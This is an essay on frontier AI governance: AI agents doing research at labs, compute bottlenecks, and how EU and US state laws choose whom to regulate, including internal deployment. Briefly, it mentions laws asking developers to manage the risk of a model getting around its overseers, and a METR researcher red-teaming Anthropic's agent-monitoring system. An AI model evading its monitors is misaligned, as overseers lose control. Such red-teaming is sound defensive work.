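Researchers in China and the United States also depend on each other's open models. Will Knight of WIRED used an AI coding agent to analyze more than 5,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers (*The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*, 2026). Llama played a key part in just over 100 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen appeared in about 60 with authors at American ones. The counts cover only cross-border use, so they don't show which model was more popular overall. But they do show that many academics in each country start from a model that a company in the other chose to release.

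### AI agents as research labour

So far, a university with few chips has been able to compete by having clever people. That changes if AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, do much of the research. Agents need chips to run, so whoever has more compute can run more of them.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. Its *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median member of its research staff used 56 times as many agent tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI pays less than its customers do, but a university laboratory would have to pay customer prices, and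 even the median researcher's use would cost several times a doctoral student's stipend. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

Researchers at these companies had expected something like this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from these companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One thought that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Ten said limited compute would lead companies to keep research-capable models for themselves, because chips that serve the public cannot do research at the same time. Of the 20 who gave a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected them to be released.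 Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and many came through personal contacts, so these proportions are a rough guide to opinion at best.

AI agents could help small groups too. A professor with two students can rent agents to write code that would once have needed a team of engineers. Whether the gap between rich and poor laboratories grows depends on how much agents speed up research and what limits it after that.

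### What the companies measured

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. By November, when OpenAI published a second report, the figure was 5.7. An agent that runs for eight hours on a useless idea counts as a full workday, so this measures effort, not progress. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown a lot.

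Task results are better evidence of how good the agents' labour is. Udinmwen reports that in November agents finished, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed about three quarters of complex coding tasks on the systems that run models for users. They needed more help on longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

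Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion in October. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) with the release of a new model. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

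On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, rather than AI that builds them alone. Google's staff were already getting such help in October. His statement still fits poorly with the October finding, which rests on the trend in an index rather than an executive's judgement about causes. The October finding therefore deserves more weight, unless much changed in the seven weeks between them.

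METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the same question for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

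| Source | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Agents' running time; experiments per researcher | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday; record number of experiments |
| OpenAI, November | Agents' running time; tasks finished without help | 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday; 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Google, October | Trend in an internal capability index; human part in code changes | Steady trend; 88% needed a person |
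| METR on Anthropic, November | Rate at which capabilities improved | About twice the earlier rate |

OpenAI's figures mostly measure inputs and activity, while Google and METR tried to measure results. So OpenAI's agents could be working far longer hours while progress at a company like Google stays on trend. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference between Google's and METR's findings because Anthropic, to avoid helping its competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

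### When the chips become the bottleneck

A simple formula called Amdahl's law explains how more labour can bring little progress. If agents make a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*]

times faster. Take a ten-week project in which people spend five weeks thinking and writing code and then wait five weeks for experiments to run. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 weeks, a speed-up of 1.8. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the pace. A laboratory that also doubled its chips, and could split the experiments between them, would finish in three weeks.

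In that example, a frontier developer would pull ahead of a university even if both rented identical agents. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers' estimate that a developer with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its compute would probably make less progress than it does now. According to Mowshowitz, METR has not yet seen a bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic has also been roughly quadrupling its compute spending every year, which would hide a shortage of chips.

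People still supply the kind of ideas that made DPO and FlashAttention valuable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published in a recent paper, which the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

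## Whom rules should target

A government that wants to influence frontier research has to decide whom its rules should target, and each way of measuring control suggests a different answer. Author lists identify people and universities, which governments can reach through visas and research-security rules, and which conferences can reach through scientific norms. Data on chip ownership suggest export controls and legal obligations for cloud companies. Lists of models identify developers, whom lawmakers can single out by the compute they use or by company features such as revenue. Evidence that academics depend on companies' tools suggests publicly funded compute. The main frontier safety laws passed so far target developers.

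### Authors, visas and research security

American immigration officers already use authorship as a test. A scientist can qualify for an O-1A visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", by meeting three of eight criteria, one of which is having written scholarly articles, including papers at major conferences. Two thirds of the NeurIPS authors who work in the United States earned their undergraduate degrees abroad, so visa rules affect a large part of the country's research community.

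Authorship is a suitable criterion for granting visas because the decision is about a person and a mistake does little harm. If an officer gives a visa to a competent researcher who never works on a frontier model, the country still gains a competent researcher. The criterion is weaker for staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, who may have published nothing for years, but applicants can also cite a high salary.

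Research-security rules depend on affiliations. Under a presidential memorandum of January 2021, American funding agencies ask grant applicants to disclose foreign posts and funding. This can expose a professor's undeclared second job in Beijing, but it doesn't cover companies that take no federal grants, and those companies do most of the work on frontier models.

Conference organisers could take the milder step of refusing papers that don't report how many GPUs they used. Hao and colleagues found that most papers on foundation models leave this out. Such a rule would improve the data on academic research but would hardly affect developers that seldom submit papers.

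### Chips, export controls and cloud customers

Export controls restrict chips by destination, regardless of who does the research there. The American controls have probably helped keep China's share of the world's compute low, and they have left Chinese companies with weaker chips on average. But they apply to the whole country, so a Chinese university studying medical images faces the same restriction as a Chinese frontier developer, although only the developer resembles the target.

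The controls also leave a gap when a Chinese customer rents chips abroad from a non-Chinese company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so its figures for China would not include chips that a Chinese developer rents this way in Malaysia. Only the cloud company is sure to know about the rental, which is the argument for requiring it to check and report its customers.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an order President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

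Resale would make the reports harder to use. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave might therefore report Microsoft as its customer, and officials would have to ask Microsoft who was using the chips. A developer could also split a project between several clouds, each of which would see only an ordinary order. An American rule would probably miss many of the government-backed computing projects outside the United States, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

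### What public compute would buy

The usual proposal for researchers who depend on companies is to give them chips. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* recommends public computing platforms and data, more money to keep leading academics in universities, more open immigration, and access for outside experts who audit companies' systems. Its main example is the National AI Research Resource, a US programme to lend academics compute and data. The planners asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026.

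The money could still support many projects if none of it went to frontier models. A budget of $2.6 billion over six years is $433 million a year, which buys about 217 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey took four GPUs and 123 days, so it needed at most 11,800 chip-hours. The budget would cover about 18,000 such projects a year, or about 1,600 at the mean of 46 GPUs. By comparison, eight leading conferences accepted only 5,889 papers on foundation models in three years.

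Academic demand for computing power clearly exceeds supply. In Canada, academics' requests for GPUs rose 25-fold between 2013 and the early 2020s, and the national platform could meet only about a fifth of them. California's law regulating frontier developers also set up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Public compute would let more academics test ideas like FlashAttention and examine open-weight models, but it would not give them a say in which ideas a developer adopts or let them look inside a closed model.

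### The legal triggers in December 2026

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Status | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (presumed), or models the Commission designates | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
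| New York RAISE Act | The same | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Filing from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The EU bases a provider's duties on its model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's actual abilities don't pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

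The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include benchmark results, autonomy, the tools a model can use and the number of registered users. Officials presume that a model has a large effect on the market once it reaches 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

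The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October, notes that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and that it takes full effect in 2028. The 10²⁵ threshold remains in place. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office used these powers on 24 August to send providers its first formal requests for information.

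In California, New York and Illinois, the rules depend on both the model and the company. New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reprints. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments.

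The bill that New York's legislature passed defined covered developers by their spending on compute, and the governor agreed to sign it only with changes that included the $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

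The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in Illinois and New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

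Revenue affects which penalties a developer faces, as well as how many duties it has. In New York and Illinois, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with a model above 10²⁶ operations must report a critical incident, but it does not face that fine if it fails to do so. For the companies that do face it, a $1 million fine is small. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and above that the maximum fine rises with turnover.

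New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose their owners. Privately held developers must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while publicly traded ones need only name holders of 50% or more. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, as it applied to do in October, it would no longer have to name partners with stakes between those figures. Developers don't have to name their chip suppliers in these filings, though SpaceX, which can end Anthropic's lease with 90 days' notice, may have more influence over the company's research than a shareholder with 6%.

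### The size of a 10²⁶ run

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. At a utilisation rate of 40%, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer could do that with 29,000 H100s in 100 days, for about $140 million at $2 an hour. The EU's line is a tenth of this, or 2,900 chips and $14 million.

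Most academics use far less computing power than either threshold. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey, with four H100s running continuously for 123 days, would perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations, one six-hundredth of the EU's threshold and one six-thousandth of the states'. Academics who adapt a downloaded model also don't become frontier developers in California and New York, because those states count only the computing power a person has used or intends to use.

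### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

The three proposals differ in how the regulator would oversee developers. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for some of what their models do unprompted, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding safety standards for developers.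 A developer could use a new model internally for months before it had to seek approval for release, so only evaluators inside the company would be well placed to observe that use.

### Five organisations under four rules

The choice of trigger is easier to judge on real organisations. Suppose a government wants to regulate the most dangerous AI research and considers four simple rules:

- a compute rule, for anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations
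- a revenue rule, for any organisation that takes in more than $500 million a year
- a cloud-reporting rule, under which cloud companies report every customer that rents enough chips for a 10²⁶ run
- an authorship rule, for the four organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2025

| Organisation | Compute | Revenue | Cloud reporting | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Caught, almost certainly | Caught | Caught, as a customer | Missed |
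| Oracle or CoreWeave | Missed | Caught | Has to file the reports | Missed |
| Meta | Caught, very probably | Caught | Mostly missed | Missed |
| DeepSeek | Probably missed | Unclear | Caught only if it rents from a covered cloud | Missed |
| Tsinghua University | Missed | Caught | Missed, unless it rents on a huge scale | Caught |

OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so the first entry is an inference. Its researchers had the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would have used about 3% of that for 100 days, so OpenAI has very likely done one.

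Revenue alone is a poor test of whom rules should target. Oracle and CoreWeave both earn billions from AI, but neither trains frontier models. It makes sense to target them only with a duty that fits their business, namely to know who their customers are.

Meta mostly uses its own chips, so a cloud-reporting rule would cover only the compute it rents from companies such as Google and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI would escape in the same way. The rule would therefore give regulators a close view of OpenAI and Anthropic but mostly leave out the other three of the five American developers with the most compute, unless lawmakers also make owners report their own use.

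DeepSeek is the hardest to place. It trained V3, its main model of late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the states'. DeepSeek's newer models may be larger, but the company could plausibly stay below 10²⁶ while making models that worry American officials. Moonshot, another Chinese developer of leading open-weight models, poses the same problem.

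The revenue test is no clearer. DeepSeek's founder also controls High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and the states count the revenue of affiliates, including companies under common control. The fund's fees could therefore push a small AI developer over $500 million. Only the EU can directly cover a popular model trained this cheaply, because the Commission can designate it. But the EU's test of 10,000 registered business users works poorly for models downloaded from public sites, since the people who download them don't register with the developer.

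Tsinghua's budget runs to billions of dollars a year, so a rule based only on revenue would cover it, along with most supermarket chains. The New York and Illinois laws would not cover it, whatever it trained, because they define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, and Tsinghua is a state university. But a large private university in Illinois would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

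The authorship rule is a poor safety measure because it covers Tsinghua but misses the other four. It would cover Google only because Google's staff still publish, and Google could avoid the rule by publishing less. That is a bad incentive when regulators already know too little about how companies build their models. Google's rank also changes with the counting rule, and legal duties should not depend on an analyst's choice of method.

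Combining compute and revenue, as the states do, works better than any of the four rules alone. The combined rule covers OpenAI and Meta, leaves out Oracle and Tsinghua, and probably misses DeepSeek.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons. Officials can detect it, because large data centres use a lot of power and space. They can deny people access to it, because chips are physical goods. They can measure it. And only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so there are few places to apply a rule. Governments could use compute to see who is doing what, to steer resources towards beneficial work, and to enforce rules.

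Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the narrower idea of a legal threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More training compute tends to mean more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before a run starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares people with little money. They want regulators to use the threshold as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, not for deciding which safety measures a developer must take.

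Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers are overconfident about which abilities appear at which scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, outperformed the next year. By the six-operations rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations (180 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens), while training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens), less than a fifth as many.

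The Llama 3 8B example is a good argument against a permanent compute threshold, but a weaker one against using compute as a filter. At any given moment, the developers with the most compute still make most of the strongest models, and Llama 3 8B was far behind Meta's own largest model. Consistent with this, Hooker suggests thresholds that move with the distribution of recent models, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

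*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A fixed threshold written for a few companies would then cover many. If the rule instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. However, developers couldn't know the threshold in advance, because a competitor's next run might change it.

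California's lawmakers chose a yearly review instead. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of both classes of developer. It must consider whether developers can tell beforehand that a definition covers them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can check it.

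Training compute does well on the first two points and badly on the third. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the details from which outsiders could work it out, so officials mostly have to trust the developer's figure. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies with audited accounts. (Conference authorship would win on all three counts, which shows that a trigger can be predictable, simple and public and still pick the wrong people.)

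### Rules for the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that lawmakers should regulate the few companies doing the most AI research instead of regulating individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes identifying these companies by features such as annual spending on AI research and development, with a billion dollars a year as one illustrative figure.

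One argument against thresholds based on training compute alone is that the size of the pre-training run predicts less than it used to. Developers now get many of their gains afterwards, through reinforcement learning and by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a similar concern. If a company can make a model more capable by spending more on running it, a threshold based on training alone misses part of the risk.

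A company's security, its treatment of employees who raise concerns and its use of unreleased models also need watching, and they don't belong to any one model. A rule triggered by the company covers all three and continues to apply between releases. This fits the evidence on compute use, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, each of which could fall below a threshold.

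The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that advised the state's governor, instead advised against relying on general features of the developer, such as its size, and preferred compute combined with other measures. Size alone does produce odd results, as Oracle and Tsinghua show. But Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test targets developers better than a revenue test. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 without having sold a product. It could spend billions on research and stay below a revenue threshold for years.

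A spending test is hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as AI research. Meta, for example, uses similar chips and methods to rank advertisements and to train frontier models. A developer could also do important work for less than a billion dollars, so this test would probably miss DeepSeek too.

The states have compromised between the two sides. They added a company test to the compute threshold, and they count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. But they still don't count compute used for experiments or by agents doing research, because it isn't part of training the model in question. That omission will matter more as developers hand more of their research to agents.

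### Whether targeting a few companies entrenches them

Critics of these laws worry that rules for a few large companies will protect those companies from competition. Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, that Google can cover more easily than a start-up can. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that governing AI through compute could concentrate power.

The objection has little force against the current state laws, because the heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenue over $500 million. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. If anything, the rules slightly favor an independent start-up, which would lose its exemption if Google bought it and it became an affiliate. The burden is heavier for a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. In Illinois, it has 90 days to hire an auditor and must pay a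 share of the state's costs of running the scheme. If officials divide those costs equally, it will pay as much as Google.

Approval rules are more likely to entrench incumbents. While waiting for permission to release a model, a large developer can live on income from its existing models, but a new company may have no other product. A rule that let the government cap the growth of capabilities would also be more likely to entrench incumbents, because it would freeze the companies' ranking too. No one has yet measured either effect, and two of the three state laws are not yet in force.

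But each exemption for smaller companies leaves some dangerous research uncovered. California's legislators admitted this, writing that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

### Research that stays inside the company

A rule that applies only once a model is released can miss the most important research. The EU AI Act covers models on the European market but not those a developer uses for "research, development or prototyping" beforehand, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. In October 2026 OpenAI posted mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Act's duties don't seem to apply to such a model while OpenAI keeps it to itself, however capable the model is.

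California and New York handle this better, because their laws count anyone who trains a frontier model as a frontier developer, whether or not the model is released. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, while in New York officials have to agree to one.

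The public learns much less than officials do. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, and the states have exempted the internal summaries from their freedom-of-information laws. Officials might know that an unreleased model is doing most of a company's research, while competitors, academics and voters do not.

The summaries may also contain very little. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California's law does not specify what a developer must disclose about internal use. Neither does the EU's code of practice, which asks for a description of how a developer has used a model to develop others. The paper proposes questions in four areas: the models' capabilities, their uses, the safeguards and the company's internal rules. For example, a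 developer would report how long agents run without a person steering them, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how much of its internal computing goes to internally deployed models.

Charnock and colleagues define "internally deployed" more broadly than most writers, who use the term only for models that nobody outside the company can use. Their definition covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. That is sensible, because a released model with access to a company's training systems can do harm that it couldn't do when serving a customer.

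Companies already publish some of this information voluntarily. OpenAI has reported how long its agents run, and Google has reported how often a person has to steer or contribute to a code change. But each chose its own measure, so the figures can't be compared, and either could stop reporting.

Disclosure also has drawbacks. If a developer announced that it had moved much of its compute to internal research, its competitors might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors. Outsiders with that kind of access can find weaknesses, as David Rein of METR did when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and discovered several new ones.

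California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on frontier AI from 1 January 2027. The report will contain anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the law does not require it to include anything from the internal-use summaries.
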